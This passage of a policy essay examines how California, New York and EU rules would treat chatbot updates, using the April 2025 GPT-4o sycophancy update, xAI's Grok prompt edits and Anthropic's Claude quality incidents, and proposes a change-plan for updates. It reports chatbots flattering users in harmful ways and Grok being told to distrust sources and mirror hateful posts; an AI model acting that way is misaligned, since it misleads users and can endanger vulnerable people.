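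| EU code of practice | Yes, if it materially changes the model's behavior | Arguable | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies |
| Digital Services Act | Only if it amounts to deploying a critical "functionality" | Same condition | Broad, including hate speech and mental well-being, but only on very large services |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same trigger. Neither law defines "substantially modified", so developers with annual revenue above $500 million decide what it means. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they decide.

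Neither OpenAI's nor xAI's published framework defines the phrase. The nearest passage in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers updates to the reports the company owes under EU rules, and gives the example of a model whose "capabilities materially change through further post-training". OpenAI could have argued either way about whether the April 2025 update fit that description. The update mainly changed how GPT-4o treated people, but OpenAI also advertised better problem-solving in science and mathematics. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company "may" run smaller evaluations at "the release of an updated model", but the framework doesn't connect that to the California report.

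This leaves each company free to decide whether an update counts after seeing the update. A change plan is supposed to prevent exactly that.

Vague wording has already led to one dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, an older set of safety rules.

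GPT-4o might also have been too small for either law to cover. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's total. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a long series of updates could push a model above that threshold.

Prompt and code edits probably fall outside both laws. The laws define a frontier model by how much training it received and mention "other software" separately, which suggests that the software around a model isn't part of it. A prompt edit also involves no training, so it would be odd to call the result a modified version of a frontier model. However, both laws define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which might include its standing instructions.

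The type of harm is a bigger obstacle. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping control. If a flattering update persuaded 60 people to stop taking essential medication and all of them died, even that might not qualify, because harmful medical advice isn't one of these categories.

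OpenAI could have published a complete report on the April update without mentioning flattery. The report would have given the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and summarized the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have published it when it released the update, so the report wouldn't have held up the launch. The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, wouldn't have applied.

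Both laws could apply indirectly, because they require large developers to follow their own frameworks. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to its framework, xAI trains its models against sycophancy and measures how sycophantic they are, as part of its work on loss of control. If xAI stopped doing so, a state might have a case. But xAI sets no maximum for sycophancy, so a very sycophantic model wouldn't by itself breach the framework. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention sycophancy.

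### The EU's exemption for planned changes

The AI Act has a rule much closer to the FDA's pre-authorized plan. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines such a modification as a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

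This definition applies to the whole system, not just the model, so it can cover all three update channels. The examples in Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, are a new operating system and a new software architecture. The recital also exempts changes in systems that keep learning after release, if the provider planned and assessed them beforehand.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers an engineer's planned edit to a prompt. The recital describes systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't fit a manual edit, but the definition excludes planned changes of any kind. I expect the definition to prevail, since a recital only helps to interpret the Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), addresses the broader unsettled question of how to treat changing systems.

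The rules for high-risk systems would not have applied to ChatGPT or Grok, because a general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. If Grok had been classified that way, the edits of May and July 2025 would have counted as unplanned on any reading, and the legal question would have been whether they affected compliance. Even then, xAI couldn't have sought a new assessment for the retired instructions in July, because it didn't know it was reactivating them.

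### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed all of it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the Commission.

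Developers who sign that chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. One such ground is a material change in the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances", and the code gives further post-training as an example of how this can happen. Sycophancy fits the term "propensity", which means a tendency to behave in some way. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before release.

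That is the only real launch gate in these rules that plainly covers a post-training refresh. It would still have depended on OpenAI recognizing the change, though the unease of OpenAI's testers might have counted as reasonable grounds and so carried some legal weight.

OpenAI's framework has since described this trigger more narrowly than the code does, mentioning changes in capabilities but not in propensities. The framework is a public summary and the passage gives examples, so OpenAI may apply the full test internally. Read literally, though, the passage would not cover an update that made a model much more flattering without changing its capabilities.

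Whether the rules would have caught the prompt edits depends on how the code is interpreted. Its safety chapter covers models, not the systems built around them, which suggests that prompts are excluded. But developers must include the system prompt in their report, and the code treats versions of a model with different safety measures as different versions. Because xAI lists system prompts among its safeguards, it would struggle to argue that rewriting one never changes the model under the code. The code's examples of risky tendencies also include one to "obscure sources of information", which fairly describes the tendency the February 2025 edit gave Grok.

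In July, xAI deliberately released a code update but, by its own account, didn't intend it to change Grok's instructions. The requirement to assess a change before release covers only a "deliberate change to a model". For other changes, the developer must update its report within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. The unauthorized edit in May is harder to classify, because the person who made it acted deliberately but, if xAI's account is right, the company didn't.

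The most doubtful point is whether the code covers the harm. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code suggests considering public mental health, discrimination and hateful or false content, which were the harms of 2025. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Williams and colleagues had produced dangerous flattery in small ones, so sycophancy might not qualify. However, under the code, doubts are to be resolved in light of how likely and severe the harm is, and ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would count strongly in favor of coverage.

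OpenAI and xAI both organize their frameworks around the four named risks. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations and election interference, and believes monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. An update like the one in April 2025 would have fallen in the area where OpenAI does the least testing before release.

The code might have been more useful after the harm occurred. A developer that learns its model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental or physical health must file an initial report within 15 days, or within 10 if someone died. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must analyze the root cause, including the replies that led to the harm. OpenAI never published such an analysis of the April update. The code wouldn't have required OpenAI to publish one, since these reports go to the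 authorities, but a regulator could have asked which of the three training changes was responsible.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to those that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess their risks every year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified". X had this designation in 2025, but ChatGPT didn't when OpenAI released the April update, so the duty didn't apply to OpenAI.

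The risks the Act covers fit the Grok incidents well, and they don't require showing that 50 people might die. They include illegal content, which can cover hate speech, and damage to fundamental rights, public debate and people's mental well-being.

The trigger fits less well. Letting Grok answer publicly under any post is clearly a functionality, but adding a sentence to its prompt or retraining the underlying model looks more like a change to an existing one. The Commission could argue that the test should be the effect on risk, and that an instruction to mirror hateful posts changes the risk more than most new functionalities do. X could reply that this reading would require an assessment before almost every edit. Under either reading, the duty depends on the company knowing what it is about to deploy, so it would have done little to prevent the July accident.

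### What authorities did about Grok

Turkey acted fastest. On July 9, 2025, after Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in replies to users, an Ankara court ordered restrictions on its content and prosecutors opened an investigation. The authorities blocked selected posts but left the chatbot available. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so the case had little to do with whether xAI had tested Grok's instructions. A government that punishes criticism of its leader could use the same power against an accurate chatbot.

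Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the same day that the government would report Grok to the Commission over its abuse of Polish politicians. The Commission fined X €120 million that December over the platform's blue check marks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, in a decision that didn't cover Grok.

The Commission opened formal proceedings about Grok on January 26, 2026, after the spread of sexualized images. It said it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok functionalities with a critical impact. The second question matters for updates because it applies the Article 34 trigger to a chatbot. But the investigation began with image generation, and opening it didn't establish that X had broken the law or that a prompt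 edit can count as a functionality. The British lawmaker's lawsuit against xAI and the suits that two US states filed in November 2026 also concern sexualized images rather than the 2025 prompt failures.

### The attorneys general and the GPT-4o lawsuits

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Of the actions US officials took, this letter came closest to addressing the April 2025 problem. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to test for such outputs before releasing a model and to let outside auditors check for them. This was essentially the pre-release check for sycophancy that OpenAI had lacked. But the letter created no new legal duty, so to enforce it, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that a company had broken an existing law,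 such as a consumer protection law.

Private lawsuits can go ahead whether or not an update triggers a regulatory duty. In a product-liability case, the plaintiffs argue that a defective design or a missing warning caused an injury, and it doesn't matter whether the defect came from training, a prompt or code. They have to show which product the injured person used, and it is easy to confuse the April 25 version of GPT-4o with GPT-4o in general.

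The best-known case can't be about the April update, because Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing it. His parents sued in August, arguing that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market in May 2024 and designed it to foster dependence. They later alleged that OpenAI had also loosened its guidance on conversations about suicide in May 2024 and February 2025. These alleged decisions would also be failures of update control, but separate from the April update. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm to misuse of ChatGPT.

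Seven more suits were filed in California courts on November 6, 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three concern survivors who described delusions or other psychological harm. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The four deaths occurred between June and August 2025, after the rollback, when ChatGPT was running the restored model or a later update of it. If GPT-4o contributed to these deaths, it was still dangerous after OpenAI withdrew the April version.

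Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that spring would have used the April version for a few days, so a claim about GPT-4o can include that version without depending on it. Dated chat logs could distinguish the April version's replies from those of other versions. A harmful reply from April 26 or 27 almost certainly came from the withdrawn model, while one from March or June did not. During the rollout and the rollback, different users could be on different versions, so identifying which model had answered would require OpenAI's own records.

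## Which kinds of update a change plan would have had to exclude

Outsiders know enough about five of the 2025 updates to compare them. xAI's July failure has two rows because the company deliberately edited Grok's prompt and then, within about two days, accidentally switched old instructions back on.

| Update | Channel | Reviewed before release? | Test that would have caught it | Time live | Who noticed |
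|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April | Post-training | Yes, and some testers had doubts | Sycophancy test against the previous version | About 5 days, including rollout and rollback | Testers beforehand, then users |
| Grok, February | System prompt | No, or carelessly | Questions about Musk and Trump under the old and new prompts | Unknown | Users who asked Grok for its instructions |
| Grok, May | System prompt | No, someone bypassed the review | 50 questions unrelated to South Africa | About half a day or less | Users on X |
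| Grok, July, deliberate edit | System prompt | xAI hasn't said | The same political questions under both prompts | About 2 days, though xAI later restored similar wording | Users on X |
| Grok, July, retired instructions | Surrounding code | Unclear | Comparison of the full instructions before and after | 16 hours | Users on X, and xAI the next morning |

The developers could have run all of these tests in 2025. Two of them, the unrelated questions and the comparison of instructions, don't require anyone to decide what a good answer looks like. But testing wouldn't have stopped all of these releases, because the developers failed in different ways.

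### Three kinds of failure

Two of the updates were too broad to pre-authorize. OpenAI could not have described the April update precisely enough for anyone to approve it in advance, since it changed how GPT-4o treated people in every conversation. In its deliberate July edit, xAI told Grok what to think of the media in general, which could affect the answer to almost any question about the news. A plan should leave out changes this broad, so that someone has to approve each one separately.

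In other cases, the developer lacked the right test or overruled people who raised concerns. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update despite its testers' unease. xAI apparently never compared Grok's full instructions before and after the July code update. The remedy is to write down the test and its pass mark beforehand, and to block the launch if the update fails, even if the A/B results are good. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behavior problems comes close to this, since it includes blocking them on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals".

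In May, xAI had a rule for prompt changes but failed to enforce it. A better test would not have helped, because whoever edited the prompt skipped the step where xAI would have run it. After the July posts, members of Congress asked in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) which "checks and measures" the company had put in place since promising them in May.

An update can fail in more than one of these ways. The April update was both too broad and badly tested, so a sycophancy test would have solved only part of the problem, because the next personality update could have gone wrong in another way that nobody was measuring. The February edit is harder to classify because xAI gave two accounts of it. If nobody reviewed the edit, xAI had no enforced review rule. If a reviewer approved it, xAI needed a test that compared Grok's answers about Musk before and after the edit.

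### What the plan would leave out

The FDA asks for changes that are specific and testable. It warns that some changes may be unsuitable for a change plan whatever the device, but notes that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. This suggests a working rule that a chatbot's plan should exclude a change if the developer can't describe its effect beforehand, or can't name a test with a pass mark that would expose the likely harm. The 2025 cases include six kinds of change that this rule would exclude.

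The April update is the reason to exclude changes to what training rewards, or to how much each reward counts. Pre-authorizing even small shifts in weight, say up to five percentage points, is unsafe, as the worked example in the GPT-4o section shows. There, the candid answer leads the flattering one by 0.2 − 0.6*w*, where *w* is the weight on user feedback. Raising *w* from 0 to 0.05 leaves a lead of 0.17, but raising it from 0.30 to 0.35 turns a lead of 0.02 into a deficit of 0.01. A developer that hasn't measured the lead doesn't know whether a small shift will reverse it.

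A plan might make an exception for more training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, provided that the balance among the rewards stayed the same. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, reinforcement learning on such problems with strong models was the only kind of update whose leakage wasn't well above the noise. Training on thumbs-up ratings wouldn't qualify, because a thumbs-up records what the user liked, which isn't something a program can check.

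OpenAI also tested its April changes one at a time and shipped them together, so a plan should exclude any bundle whose parts have only passed separately. FDA asks manufacturers to test planned changes both individually and in aggregate. With ten changes, for example, the developer has to test only the combination it means to ship, not all 1,023 possible ones. Once that combination passes the full set of tests, the plan no longer needs to exclude it for this reason.

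Small changes can also add up over successive updates. If four updates each alter up to 5% of the decisions they should have left alone, the last version may differ from the original on up to 20% of them. Usama and Qadir add up their certificates in this way to limit drift over a model's lifetime. A plan could set such a limit and require new approval once the running total reaches it.

A new default personality fails the working rule for a different reason. It affects every conversation, so there are none outside its scope to check. People also disagree about what a better personality would be, and the easiest measure, whether users like it, favors flattery. Developers also can't rely on their own sense of how much they have changed the model. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

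A personality that users pick from a menu is easier to control, because anyone who doesn't pick it should see no change, and the developer can test whether that is true. The personality would still need a sycophancy test, since the people who choose a "friendly" chatbot may be the ones who most enjoy its approval.

In February, in May and in the deliberate July edit, someone told Grok what to conclude or whom to distrust. A plan should exclude prompt lines that fix a stance or bar sources on a contested subject, because people can't agree in advance on what would count as success, as they can for a change meant to shorten replies. If an engineer tells Grok to distrust journalists, people will disagree about which of the resulting answers are right, and the company may have an interest in some of them.

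The plan would have to name the contested subjects, because otherwise the team writing an edit could decide that its subject wasn't contested. The list should include the company, its owners and its competitors. The employee who wrote the February prompt line seems to have thought it would help xAI, and might not have seen it as political. Most safety instructions could stay off the list. Directing someone who mentions suicide to a crisis line is also a fixed stance, but hardly anyone contests it.

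Instructions to mirror users caused much of the trouble on July 8, if xAI's ablations are right. ChatGPT's prompt apparently contained one until April. Such an instruction lets whoever writes the next message decide part of what the chatbot will say, so the developer can't know what it is approving. A plan should exclude instructions to mirror a user's tone, opinions or attitude, but not every kind of imitation. One of the retired Grok instructions was to reply in the language of the post. A program can check whether the languages match, and answering a Spanish post in Spanish doesn't make Grok share the poster's views.

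To prevent the July accident, a change plan would have had to exclude code changes that alter which instructions reach the model. Developers should be especially wary of retired instructions, which were approved for an older model and alongside different instructions. A programmer may not know that a code change affects the prompt, so the developer should compare the full instructions before and after, and treat any unexpected difference as a prompt edit that needs its own approval. xAI's repair would have needed the same comparison. According to Engadget, the company removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", a much larger change to the same software.

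### What could stay inside

The clearest candidate is an exact return to a version that has already passed the tests. The developer can describe it completely in advance, and checking it requires only comparing hashes. It is also the change that developers most need to make quickly. The Decoder reported that xAI ended the May incident by restoring the previous prompt.

"Exact" has to cover the model, the prompt and the code together. The July accident also brought back old text, but xAI's code added it to the current prompt instead of restoring a whole earlier version. This created a new combination that no earlier approval covered. OpenAI's April rollback is a borderline case because the company restored an older model but may have kept the prompt it had rewritten on Sunday night.

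Rolling back an update also restores the old version's faults. The March version of GPT-4o was already too flattering, and OpenAI had no test that would have shown this. Returning to the less harmful version still made sense in an emergency. But a plan could limit how long a restored version can run without passing the current tests, so that a hurried rollback doesn't stay in use for a hundred days.

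Several more ordinary changes also meet the working rule:

- Code changes that leave the model's full instructions identical.
- Prompt edits that correct a checkable fact, such as the name of a product feature.
- Prompt edits whose result a program can count, such as a limit on the length of replies.
- Narrow retraining on questions with checkable answers, if the developer declares the scope beforehand and measures leakage.
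- Changes to servers that nobody intends to affect the replies.

This is a short list compared with UpDoc's, because a chatbot has no separate dose calculation to protect.

### Objections

#### The exclusions may cover most chatbot updates

OpenAI described all five of its major GPT-4o updates as "focused on changes to personality and helpfulness". It probably could not have shipped any of them under this plan, so the plan may not seem worth writing.

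This objection is largely right for model updates. But a change left out of the plan can still be made if someone approves it separately, ideally someone who isn't responsible for user growth, and five such decisions in a year is not many. If each decision had delayed an improvement by a week, that seems a small drawback for a check that might have stopped the April update. The plan would save time mainly on the many small code changes and factual edits that developers make between model updates.

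If a manufacturer can't fix the problems in a proposed change plan, it can withdraw the plan and FDA may still authorize the device. Later significant changes then go through ordinary review. A chatbot developer whose plan covered almost no updates would be in much the same position.

#### It may be better to sort updates by measured effect

The category of an update is easy to dispute. An engineer could present a change of political slant as a change of tone, and OpenAI misjudged the size of its own update. Measuring what an update does would avoid such disputes, and there is good evidence that the type of update matters less than one might think. Across the 256 variants that Usama and Qadir trained, leakage closely tracked how far the new model's probabilities had moved from the old model's on questions outside the declared scope. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the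 two orderings matched perfectly, and the training method made little difference to this relationship. A plan could therefore cap this shift in probabilities instead of excluding categories of update.

The relationship holds for multiple-choice decisions, but on open-ended chat even an unchanged model could not get a certificate. A cap on the average effect would also miss small, concentrated changes. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns who spreads misinformation on X. The February edit could have changed all of those answers while adding only 0.01 percentage points to the share of all answers that changed. To catch it, someone would have had to decide in advance that questions about xAI's owner needed a separate test, which is already a judgment about categories.

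The two approaches work better together. A developer knows what kind of change an update is before any work begins, so the kind can determine who has to approve it. Measurement can then determine whether the update passes. If an otherwise permitted update has a large measured effect, it should be removed from the plan. An excluded change should stay excluded even if its measured effect is small, because the developer may have measured the wrong thing.

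#### Slower prompt edits would delay repairs

On Sunday night, OpenAI edited the prompt to reduce flattery. This changed the default personality, so the exclusions as they stand would have delayed a sensible fix until someone could approve it.

The plan therefore needs an emergency route. A developer could record the fault that an urgent edit is meant to correct and have a colleague on call approve the edit within minutes. The edit would expire after three days unless it had passed the ordinary tests. OpenAI's edit could have gone out the same night, but without passing those tests it would have expired on Wednesday, a day after the company finished the rollback.

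An emergency route is easy to abuse. In February, xAI was already using the prompt as a stopgap against embarrassing answers, and someone could have submitted the line about Musk and Trump as another urgent fix. The route should exclude any edit that bars sources or concerns the company's owners. The developer could still have the chatbot decline to answer questions on those subjects for a few days. Users would get worse service, but they could at least see that something was missing.

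#### A plan doesn't stop someone who bypasses it, or an owner who wants the change

A company can do a lot to stop employees from changing prompts without review. It can set its servers to reject any prompt that lacks digital signatures from two people. Someone with enough access could still bypass this check, but doing so would take planning and leave traces. Only the people who run the servers can set up the check, and describing it in a written plan doesn't put it in place.

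Owners are harder to constrain. A researcher quoted in Newsday said it was "awfully easy" for the people in charge of these algorithms to manipulate the version of the truth the algorithms give. A company's own plan can't prevent this, because the owner can order a new one. An FDA-authorized plan for a medical device does bind the owner, since departing from it generally makes the device illegal to sell.

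A plan without a law behind it can at most make the override visible. The company could publish its exclusions and let an outside auditor see a log of every change, including emergency ones. An owner who wanted the chatbot to distrust the media would then have to break a public promise. This would probably deter an owner who preferred to act quietly, but it would do less to deter Musk, who announced that he wanted to change Grok's politics and asked X users to help.

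### Checking the exclusions against Anthropic's postmortems

Exclusions based on five updates at two companies may apply to few other cases. Anthropic, for example, has published reports on two periods of poor quality in its chatbot Claude, and neither involved flattery or politics.

| Anthropic's change | When it affected users | Would an exclusion have covered it? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
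| Less thinking by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | No | None fits |
| Code that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Only if worded more broadly | Missing test |
| Prompt line limiting length | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Partly, as a bundle | Missing test |
| Three server faults | August and September 2025 | No | Missing test |

The 2026 changes affected the programming assistant Claude Code and related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in the product, but users still complained, and the company reversed the decision after 34 days.

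That episode doesn't match any of the three kinds of failure. The change was narrow, Anthropic had tested the quality it was giving up, and nobody broke a rule. The company misjudged how much its users would mind the loss. The exclusion for default personality could cover this case if it applied to any default that trades quality for something else. There is a good argument for this broader wording, because people rarely change defaults. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic added start-up notices and a selector to make the setting clearer. The broader wording would also cover OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to shorten GPT-5.2's thinking time.

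The second change was meant to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

Comparing the system prompt before and after the change would not have revealed the bug, because it affected the conversation history. The exclusion for code changes should therefore cover everything the model receives, not just its instructions. Even then, finding the bug would have required testing a session that sat idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. Anthropic had put the change through human and automated code reviews, several layers of testing and use by its own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to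 reproduce inside the company. Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review may catch more such faults as models improve.

The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited text between the model's actions to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more. Claude wrote less, but its code got worse. The standard proposed above would have treated this edit as safe to pre-authorize because a program can count words, but a word count does not measure code quality. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without seeing a decline. It then ran broader evaluations with individual lines removed from the prompt, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The company removed the line after four days.

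Edits that limit length therefore belong in a plan only if the developer also tests the quality of the work. If a model's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, the developer would need to run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. It would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. The exclusion for bundles partly covers this case, since Anthropic found that the line hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, and it had shipped the line alongside a new model.

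Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep testing the effect of each line. It will also gradually roll out any changes that might make the model less intelligent. These steps resemble the testing protocol in an FDA plan, except that Anthropic has not stated a pass mark.

The exclusions fail most clearly for the 2025 faults in Claude's infrastructure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some replies, and chose lower-quality responses too often. The routing fault affected up to 16% of requests to one model,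 Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chishti and colleagues. None of these faults involved a new reward, personality or prompt. Under the plan proposed here, Anthropic could have made the server changes without asking anyone, because nobody intended them to affect the replies.

Excluding all server changes would be unworkable, especially for a company that runs its models on three hardware platforms. Continuous checks would be more practical. A developer could send the same programming tasks to every group of servers each hour and compare how often the answers pass. A simple program could also count characters from the wrong alphabet. Comparing the text of the replies would not work, because too many replies change when requests are merely grouped differently.

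Anthropic was slow to find the faults in both periods. It admitted that the 2025 problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, and its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it did not announce fixes for all of them until September 12. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes in 2026 reached different groups of users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced them.

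The company credits its users, particularly those who sent feedback or posted examples its engineers could reproduce, with finding the 2026 faults. People notice and complain when their code stops working, but most of those who tried the April GPT-4o update before its release seem to have liked it. A developer can therefore reasonably rely on complaints to help monitor a server change, but it needs a separate test for flattery before changing a model's personality.
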